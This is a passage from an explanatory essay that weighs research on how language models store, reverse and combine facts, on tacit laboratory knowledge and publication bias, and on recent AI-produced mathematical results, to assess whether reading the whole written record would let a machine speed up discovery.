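| Combining it with the manual | "What is Kestrin's compound good for?" | preventing rust |

Bostrom's machine needs all four abilities, especially the last. Researchers usually test these abilities with invented facts, because the answer to a question about a real chemist may already be in the model's training data.

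### How often a model has to see a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models only on these biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

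When each person had only one biography, a model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large that trained on the text 1,350 times also failed. Five differently worded versions of each biography raised the score to 41%, and five versions with the same sentences in different orders raised it to 70%. With both kinds of variation, the model answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

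To find out why, the researchers tried to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, they nearly always failed until the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned how a particular string of sentences continues, and hadn't linked the employer to the person. Similarly, a model might complete Kestrin's article correctly without linking dorvane to Kestrin. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the researchers could predict nearly all the facts as soon as the person's name appeared.

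Varying only some people's biographies also helped the model answer questions about the others. Mixing the practice questions into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, helped too and brought the score to 86.6% with a single biography per person. The failure therefore depends a good deal on how the training is organised.

Well-known facts get this variation because many people write about them, but a finding from one obscure article doesn't. Developers have started to add it themselves. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text, includes passages that a language model has rewritten. Nvidia found that models with 8 billion weights scored 7 points higher on average after training on it than after training on a collection that was filtered but not rewritten (cited in Allen-Zhu 2026, another instalment of *Physics of Language Models*). Better filtering may explain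 part of that gap.

A model also needs room for the facts. In a 2024 instalment of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and worked out how many bits each model had stored. The models held about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight.

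Storage space is therefore not much of an obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion weights could hold. If the Library of Congress's books contained as much knowledge per word, about 640 billion weights would be enough to store it, or fewer if the books repeat one another.

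The hardware that DeepSeek used could process the Library's books once in about nine days. At the same rate, 100 passes would take two and a half years, and 1,000 would take 25. These figures overstate the time needed for common knowledge, because a large web collection might contain the capital of the United States a million times. A bigger model also needs fewer repetitions. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a model with twice as many weights can store the same facts after a tenth of the exposures, which takes about a fifth of the computing. But the model still has to read a result many times if it appears in only one article.

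Worthless text in the training data reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a marker, similar to a website's name, to the start of each useful passage reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

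### Using a fact in reverse

Someone who learns that Kestrin discovered dorvane can also say who discovered dorvane. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people such as film directors and composers, using 30 wordings of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order.

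When prompted with a description, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first. If they had put the name first, it never gave the right name and assigned it no higher probability than a random name. Using larger models, adding more facts and training on other facts in both orders made no difference.

The researchers also found signs of the problem with facts about real people. Given ten tries at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. GPT-4's developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

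A model that learns by predicting the next token practises going from Kestrin to dorvane but not back. Other kinds of training can help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a model with a different training objective scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which doubled the number of training tokens. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders even across the entire internet.

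Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised the score of a model with a billion weights on reversal tests from almost zero to 50%. But success on these tests may not mean that a model understands the fact as a person does. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if the training makes the model predict the name it will later need, and that the model seems to store the two directions as separate facts, where a person would need to learn only one.

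### Combining facts from different documents

To say what Kestrin's compound is good for, a model has to recall that the compound is dorvane and then recall what dorvane does. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A model can recall the facts one after the other if it writes out its reasoning. If it answers at once, it has to recall both during a single pass through its layers, the successive stages of calculation that produce each token, so it must recall the first fact early enough in the pass to use it in looking up the second.

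Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional couples, giving each person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They phrased the training questions in 30 ways. For 450 couples, they also trained the models on the combined question of where the person's spouse was born. For the other 243, the models answered questions about the separate facts almost perfectly, and did well on the combined question if they wrote out the intermediate step. If they had to answer without writing it out, they did no better than chance.

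Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the facts in the right order across its layers didn't help. But the model did better than chance when both facts came in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one of the facts was real. For example, it learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala and then had to say who created that language. It answered about 20% of such questions immediately, although it knew nearly all of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones.

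When both facts are real, a model's success at combining them depends heavily on what links them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the link was a country, but 5% when it was a year. Larger models tended to do better, and how much better also depended on the type of link.

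Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model learns "dorvane" as a word to say when asked about Kestrin, but in a form it can't use to look up what dorvane does. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence for this in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Shi taught the models changed facts, such as a person's new nationality, and asked questions that depended on them, such as who was head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same kinds of question about facts they had already learned. In one model, the internal state that should have represented the new country was usually closer to the old one.

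Shi then added a training step that pulled this internal state towards the one the model has when it reads the new country's name. The scores rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than those for the models' own knowledge. This is good evidence that the models could already combine facts and that fine-tuning had stored the new ones badly. However, Shi's tests linked people to things the models already knew about, such as countries, whereas dorvane would be new to the models.

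Experiments with small models trained from scratch also suggest that the problem lies in training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model could use a fact in a new two-hop question if it had practised using that fact as the last step of other two-hop questions. It always failed if it had only seen the fact by itself. They largely overcame this by running the text through the same layers twice, so that the same layers could look up both facts.

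In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that the success of this kind of repair can depend on what a model is trained to predict. Two of their modified models answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answers. When the researchers trained such a model to predict every token, as developers do with ordinary language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it still recalled both facts. More training on text could therefore make a model worse at combining what it had read.

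### Facts that no document states

A machine that learned from the whole record might also notice something that many documents hint at but none states, even without the starting point that a two-hop question provides. Suppose Kestrin never named the town where she worked in her letters, but in each one gave the train fare from her laboratory to a different city. A reader who had all the letters could work out the town. According to *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models can similarly infer structure from separate training documents and put it into words.

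This is the most favourable result for Bostrom's machine, because the model combines the documents while it is learning, before anyone asks a question. It doesn't contradict the failures on two-hop questions. The results may differ because every letter pushes the model's weights towards the same town, whereas nothing in Kestrin's article pushes them towards rust. Swanson's discovery was more like the rust example.

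### Putting the sources in front of the model

Many of these failures disappear when the relevant text is in the model's prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in a prompt. On reversals of the celebrity facts that Berglund's team had invented, the fine-tuned model scored almost zero, while the model with the facts in its prompt scored almost perfectly.

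Putting the text in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts fitted together. To test this, the researchers took a realistic hierarchy of animals and objects, replaced the important words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. Fine-tuning alone now led to some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this was because related facts elsewhere in the text supported the same conclusions. Real scientific literature is also full of related facts, so experiments with isolated sentences may underestimate how well models learn from text. Both methods struggled when the documents gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

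*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally learned artificial languages no better from prompts than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better on examples like those in training, and the two methods did equally well on less similar examples.

The main drawback of a prompt is its limited size. A million tokens would hold only about ten average books, so a person or program has to choose them from the whole library. Longer prompts can also interfere with the model's answers, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues used only an eighth of the documents in their largest collections.

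A short prompt doesn't guarantee success either. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required linking two of these statements. The models had been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or reason. Most did about as well as guessing, which would score 33%. Ordinary models with 8 billion weights scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of this kind of reasoning from early in pretraining.

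### Rewriting the library

Developers can have a model work through the text in advance and then train it on what it writes, instead of relying on a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to draw conclusions by linking each document with the rest of the collection. Fine-tuning on both the original text and the new text greatly improved the results, which in many cases were better than with the documents in the prompt.

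*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a larger version of this approach. GPT-4 turned a collection of 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of new text on the same material, and the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the result. Each doubling of the new text raised the model's score on questions about the original collection by about the same number of points. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts the final gain at 80% of what the model would have gained from having access to the sources while answering. Simple rephrasing soon stopped helping much, so the new text had to present the material in more varied ways.

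This takes 350 tokens of new text for every token of the original. The Library's books would require about 875 trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimated stock of public text written by people. DeepSeek's hardware would need almost nine years to train on that much, compared with nine days for the original books. A hundred times as many processors could cut the training time to about a month, not counting the computing needed to write the new text.

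So with present methods, a model can't master a library by reading it once. This limit may come more from the methods than from reading itself. Shi's repair needed no worked examples of two-hop questions, and *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason internally that worked nearly as well as written reasoning on two-hop questions. Both repairs are still far from producing a model that can take in a new scientific article and connect it with everything else it knows.

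### Whether reasoning at the time of use is enough

If a model can connect facts when it needs them, it may not matter that it didn't connect them while reading. The best evidence for this is Balesni's experiment, in which models that did no better than chance when they answered at once did well after writing out a single intermediate step. They already had the knowledge and needed only a few extra tokens to use it.

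Models can also do well when they have documents to consult. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models from six laboratories on questions that required several linked look-ups. On questions with two look-ups, every model scored 100% under the easier conditions and at least 91.7% when the evidence was buried among other material. Longer chains were harder, and one model fell to 68% on questions with four look-ups and buried evidence.

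*CRiT-QA* (2026) used a harder test, in which the documents contained plausible false chains alongside the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, got 45% of the two-step questions and 41% of the four-step ones exactly right. A machine searching the real literature would also find plausible false chains, so this test may better predict how it would do.

Reasoning can't help if the model fails to recall the next fact, as could happen with Swanson's discovery. A model might have learned to go from fish oil to blood viscosity and from Raynaud's to blood viscosity, but not the reverse. It could then start from either one and reach blood viscosity, but it would have to go backwards to reach the other.

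A search engine avoids this problem, because a search for blood viscosity can find both groups of articles regardless of the word order in their sentences. A model that could search and reason would have had a good chance of finding Swanson's connection if someone had asked it what might help people with Raynaud's. Slow integration probably matters little for questions that people think to ask.

Connections that nobody asks about are harder to find, because an article about fish oil gives a model no particular reason to look up cold fingers. The model would have to check each article against all the others, so the computation needed to compare every pair of papers becomes a problem again. Lampinen and colleagues could ask a model to link each document with all the others because their whole collection fitted into one prompt.

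## What the written record leaves out

A machine that could use everything it had read would still know only what people had written down. Bostrom's argument depends on written knowledge being enough for skill in most subjects, and people who study working laboratories have long doubted that it is.

### Know-how that stays in the laboratory

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but can't explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), defines it in practical terms as whatever scientists can pass on in person but can't, or don't, put into words, formulas or diagrams.

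Collins's best-known example, first described in *The TEA Set* (1974), comes from the early 1970s, when laboratories were trying to copy a new carbon dioxide laser called the TEA laser. The journals contained very good information about how to build it, he recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), but everyone who worked from articles alone built something that looked like a laser but didn't work. The problem was the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows the wire only as a line, so builders naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) too high. People who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

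The course page *Collins* quotes two more findings from Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*. Nobody succeeded in building a laser with help from a middleman who hadn't built one, and some people failed even after long contact with someone who had. The first finding is a problem for a machine that learns only by reading, because, like the middleman, it wouldn't have built a laser.

Collins's 2000 paper on sapphire describes a slower case. For about twenty years, a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals had a quality factor (a measure of how slowly vibrations die away) of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until June 1999, when a Glasgow team measured more than 100 million with a Russian colleague present. They had learned from him to vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before believing a low reading, and to hang the crystal on a much shorter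 thread. A Russian publication had included a diagram with a short thread, but readers could easily take it for a rough sketch.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge. A machine would need something different to acquire each of them.

| Kind | What it covers | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Tricks that a laboratory keeps secret or a journal has no room for | Someone willing to publish them |
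| Mismatched salience | Details the expert doesn't think to mention and the learner doesn't think to ask about | A long conversation with the expert |
| Ostensive | Things that people can show but can't describe | Video, or a demonstration |
| Unrecognised | Habits that matter without anyone knowing it | Records of successful and failed attempts to compare |
| Uncognizable | Abilities that people use without knowing how, such as speaking grammatically | A very large number of examples |

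Collins considers the last kind the most philosophically contentious, since some people believe science will never explain such abilities in terms of the brain. Yet language models learned to write grammatically from text alone, without anyone giving them the rules. The other kinds may be harder to learn from text, because however much of it there is, it may never mention a detail such as the length of the wire.

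Some know-how missing from the written record is written down later. The reason the copied lasers failed, for example, is now in print, so a machine can learn it by reading. Collins describes several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, including better scientific understanding and ready-made equipment that does the delicate part. But he also expects new experiments to keep going through a stage when nobody fully understands them. A machine that read the whole record would therefore have a lot of the older know-how but be weakest on the newest experiments, where it would have to outdo the specialists.

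### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model trained on a large amount of text can make up for a missing teacher. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a biology laboratory with safety training but no technical instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025.

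Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 40% of the first group and 19% of the second would succeed. With so few successes in either group, they could easily have missed a real benefit. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes the possibility of no effect. People with the models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

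This is only indirect evidence about Bostrom's machine, because the trial measured what novices did with a model's advice, not what the model knew. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, so the models often gave advice without images of the work. Stronger models have come out since.

The trial also gives some reason to think that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it seems. The researchers expected the cell culture task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than written exchanges.

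A machine could make up for part of what text lacks by watching video. A film of a working TEA laser shows where the capacitor is, whether or not the person filming knows it matters. A model could also watch a technician through a camera and give advice, or learn from laboratory instrument readings. Existing video would be a second overhang, which a machine could work through quickly once it understood what it saw. But new recordings and readings would arrive only as fast as people and instruments produced them, so any gain that depended on them couldn't come within weeks.

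### Published errors and missing failures

A machine that learned from the whole written record would also learn its mistakes. Several large projects have repeated published experiments to check their results. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments (2016) and then 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* (2018). In cancer biology, Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers.

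| Field | What the researchers repeated | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 studies, 97 of them with positive results | 36% |
| Economics | 18 experiments | 61% |
| Social science | 21 experiments | 62% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects that they could score on a common scale | 40% |

The projects chose their studies and defined success in different ways, so their rates can't be used to rank the fields. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. Moscow's sapphire measurements would have counted as a failure for twenty years, though they were correct. Errington's team had planned to repeat 193 experiments, but found that none of the papers described an experiment fully enough to repeat without asking the original researchers. A reader who sees that two laboratories disagree may therefore be unable to tell whether one made an error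 or a paper left out a detail.

Unpublished failures are a worse problem, because reading more doesn't correct for them. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it by comparing 25 treated people with 25 untreated ones. The measured effect has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, and about one team in ten will get a result that large by luck. If journals print only those results, the average published effect will be about 0.7, more than three times the true one. A machine that read a hundred such papers would find that they agreed, but it would miss more than nine hundred unpublished results.

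*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) measured this bias by comparing journals with the files of the US drug regulator. The regulator had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. Researchers published all but one of those 38. They left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and presented 11 as if they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the regulator's figure was 51%.

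The regulator's files are text too, and a machine that read them alongside the journals could correct the picture. Reading everything may also help a machine find errors, since people rarely compare a paper with all the others on its subject. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski et al., 2024) describes a language-model system that checked 93 randomly chosen biology papers against the rest of the literature. The system flagged an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with about 70% of them.

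When two papers contradict each other, a model may be able to make a fair guess at which is right. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) trained a program on papers whose findings had passed or failed replication. The program then predicted the outcomes for other papers about as well as prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the results. A machine that discounted doubtful papers in this way would judge the literature better than most people who use it. But it couldn't recover the result of a trial that nobody had reported. It could only infer from the pattern of published results that some were probably missing.

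### Waiting for experiments

Many questions would need new observations, however reliable the literature became. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, therefore doubts that faster thinking could speed up progress very much. As *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his view, slower processes would soon hold progress back.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of reading and reasoning and six of experiments. A machine that did the reading and reasoning instantly would finish in six years, about 1.7 times as fast. One that did them only ten times as fast as people would take 6.4 years, so it would still get most of the benefit. In general, if a share s of a project's time falls to zero, the project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

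If every project in a field sped up by a factor of 1.7, the field would gain two-thirds of a year on its old trend each year. It would need about fifteen years to build the ten-year lead that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. This would be a lasting rise in the growth rate instead of a jump.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call a task a weak link if output can't exceed what that task allows, however well everything else goes. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

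(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula matches the research project, and a 40% share gives a factor of 1.7. The factor rises to 4.6 when σ is 0.75 and grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which lowers the factor to 1.2. They estimate that work someone could do at a computer makes up about a third of the US economy, so with their σ, perfectly automating all of it would raise output by just under a fifth.

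Their historical evidence supports this. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, because better machines for the same tasks would soon have stopped helping. But the estimate depends on how fast automation spread, which they measured by asking ChatGPT to judge when machines took over each of a long list of tasks. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation spread half as fast as they measured, their lowest estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

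Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040, and income in their equations would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Both forecasts depend on machines taking over physical work as well as thinking, which reading alone wouldn't achieve.

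Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) calculates that if machines account for 20% of research spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 2%. The benefit shrinks as machines improve, because the remaining tasks make up a growing share of the cost. Even if a very capable machine designed a cancer drug, people would still need to test the drug in cells, animals and patients.

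In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that people still have to decide which hypothesis a computer should test. Bostrom's machine might take over that job. The best reply to Kelly is that a scientist who knew everything in the literature could choose experiments better and so need fewer of them. The table applies this to the ten-year project, assuming that reading and reasoning take no time.

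| Experiments still needed | Length of project | Speed-up | Time for the field to gain ten years on its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 years | 1.7 times | 15 years |
| Half | 3 years | 3.3 times | 4.3 years |
| A tenth | 7 months | 17 times | 8 months |

How much a machine can speed up research depends far more on how many experiments it can avoid than on how fast it reads. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. For a ten-year project with six years of experiments to speed up tenfold, the experiments would have to take at most one year.

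In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) give some support to this hope. They treat the main difficulty of science as a search through a vast number of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests, and expect AI to be good at searching. Their model multiplies four terms, one for each of these stages, to get scientific productivity, so a tenfold improvement in design alone would make science ten times as productive. That is much more optimistic than adding up the years, though they warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the overall gain for a long time.

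In 2004, King and colleagues measured the effect of choosing experiments better, using a robot that worked out what certain yeast genes do. The robot started with existing knowledge of yeast and chose each experiment based on the results so far. This cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment next, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. But the robot chose only about as well as people did, and a machine would have to choose much better than skilled researchers to shorten their projects.

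Laboratories can also save time by running experiments in parallel if none depends on another's result, but running them in parallel doesn't shorten a single slow observation. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however many patients it includes and however well the researchers designed it.

Mathematics has almost none of these delays, which may help explain why AI has produced new mathematical results sooner than new medical treatments. If reading and reasoning take up 99% of a project, making them instant speeds it up a hundredfold. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, and programmers can test most code just as quickly, although they may need months to find out whether anyone wants the finished program. A machine's gain from reading could therefore be enormous in mathematics but modest in medicine, which makes Bostrom's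 claim about general problem-solving harder to defend.

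## What machines that have read the record have discovered so far

Language models that have read much of the public record have begun to produce results that experts take seriously, mostly in mathematics. But if Bostrom's argument is right, the gain from reading should come in many fields at once and stand out from the earlier trend.

Most of the evidence comes from company announcements. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists weaknesses in such announcements that Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, they often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped, and part of the answer may already have been in the literature. A discovery supports the reading argument only if it was new, someone has checked it, and it came from wide reading rather than heavy search, further training, software tools or a person's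 guidance.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test meant to avoid most of these weaknesses. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open. He picked the ones he found hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each AI model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then checked whether the model had settled the exact statement without adding assumptions.

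OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models tested settled none. Astra also disproved a third, but the attempt cost $405. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total number of conjectures settled to five.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
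| 1 | A set of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can fit into a smaller range than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network that is close enough to two-colourable needs at most three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers have many more prime factors than anyone had proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
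| 571 | The most links a network can have while avoiding some fixed pattern can grow as any fractional power of its size from 1 up to 2 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Epoch's 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

The five results are very probably new. Problems marked open on Bloom's site sometimes have forgotten solutions, but mathematicians have studied most of these 68 heavily in recent decades. The variety among repeated solutions to the same problem is also evidence against a forgotten source, because a model reciting one old proof would be more likely to give the same argument every time. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

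It's less clear that wide reading produced them. The models had no internet access during the test, but they could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In an earlier test by Adamczewski on a similar set of problems, access to the same papers made no difference to the score. Models probably learn from many of those papers in training, so the earlier test shows only that access adds little for a model that may already have read them.

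The proof of problem 548 is short enough to show what kind of discovery it was. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree (a connected network without loops) on k points. With ten points, for example, more than 15 links should guarantee every tree on five points. Astra's proof counts the ways to put all n points in order and then pick a later point linked to the first. If the network has m links, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways. An argument by induction shows that if some tree on k points is missing, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. So m is at most (k − 2)n/2, and any network with more links must contain the tree.

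Judging by Bloom's summary, this argument takes only counting and induction. Every specialist knew both, but people missed the argument for more than sixty years. Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 are elementary too. Problem 571 may be different, because Bloom considers its proof the hardest of the five and expects it will take some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

An earlier AI solution to one of Erdős's problems, described in Quanta Magazine, fits the reading argument better. It drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. A model has read about both subjects, while a specialist in one might never have tried the other.

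The test may also underrate the models, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page resolution of another Erdős problem. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep known result that the 18-page version could cite.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

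A week later, OpenAI announced a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model found a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force, but the proof doesn't settle what happens without one.

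The result has passed a check in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that this makes mathematicians confident that it is correct. People have been slower to check the 166-page paper. In Science News's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it "on the human side". A Lean check also doesn't show what the proof means for other problems.

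OpenAI says it found the proof by running about 10,000 copies of the model at the same time. The copies exchanged messages and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Across all the problems in the effort, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. About 130 billion of those went into Navier–Stokes, or very roughly a million tokens for every token in the finished paper. OpenAI researchers estimated that running the agents cost millions of dollars, according to Science News.

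The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which may have helped, but OpenAI's staff also helped them. The staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and partway through they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

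OpenAI may also have had a hint. It says it began after hearing a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had used language models to solve a forced version of the problem without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing only after learning of their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

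Even a rumour that a problem has been solved is valuable, because people can learn from it where a large search is likely to succeed. A machine that read only published text would not have had access to the rumour.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, which works out to about nine groups of results per hundred problems. Earlier searches of Erdős's list had settled about two problems per hundred, many of them by finding old papers, but the two sets of problems differ too much for a close comparison.

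The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service, so most took far less effort than Navier–Stokes. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve efficiently even approximately. Another claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the most famous open conjecture about prime numbers.

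OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, as Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, since nobody could have read 722 research papers carefully so quickly.

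Many of the proofs have Lean versions, which makes them much more reliable than the rest. An independent panel of mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted has said that the release answers hundreds of open questions, but International Business Times reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so it is hard to tell how much people guided the model. OpenAI was clearer about ten results it had announced in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model produced the mathematical arguments, and that people helped to write the papers and put the proofs into Lean.

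All 68 conjectures on Epoch AI's list were open in August. Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of them had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's manuscripts.

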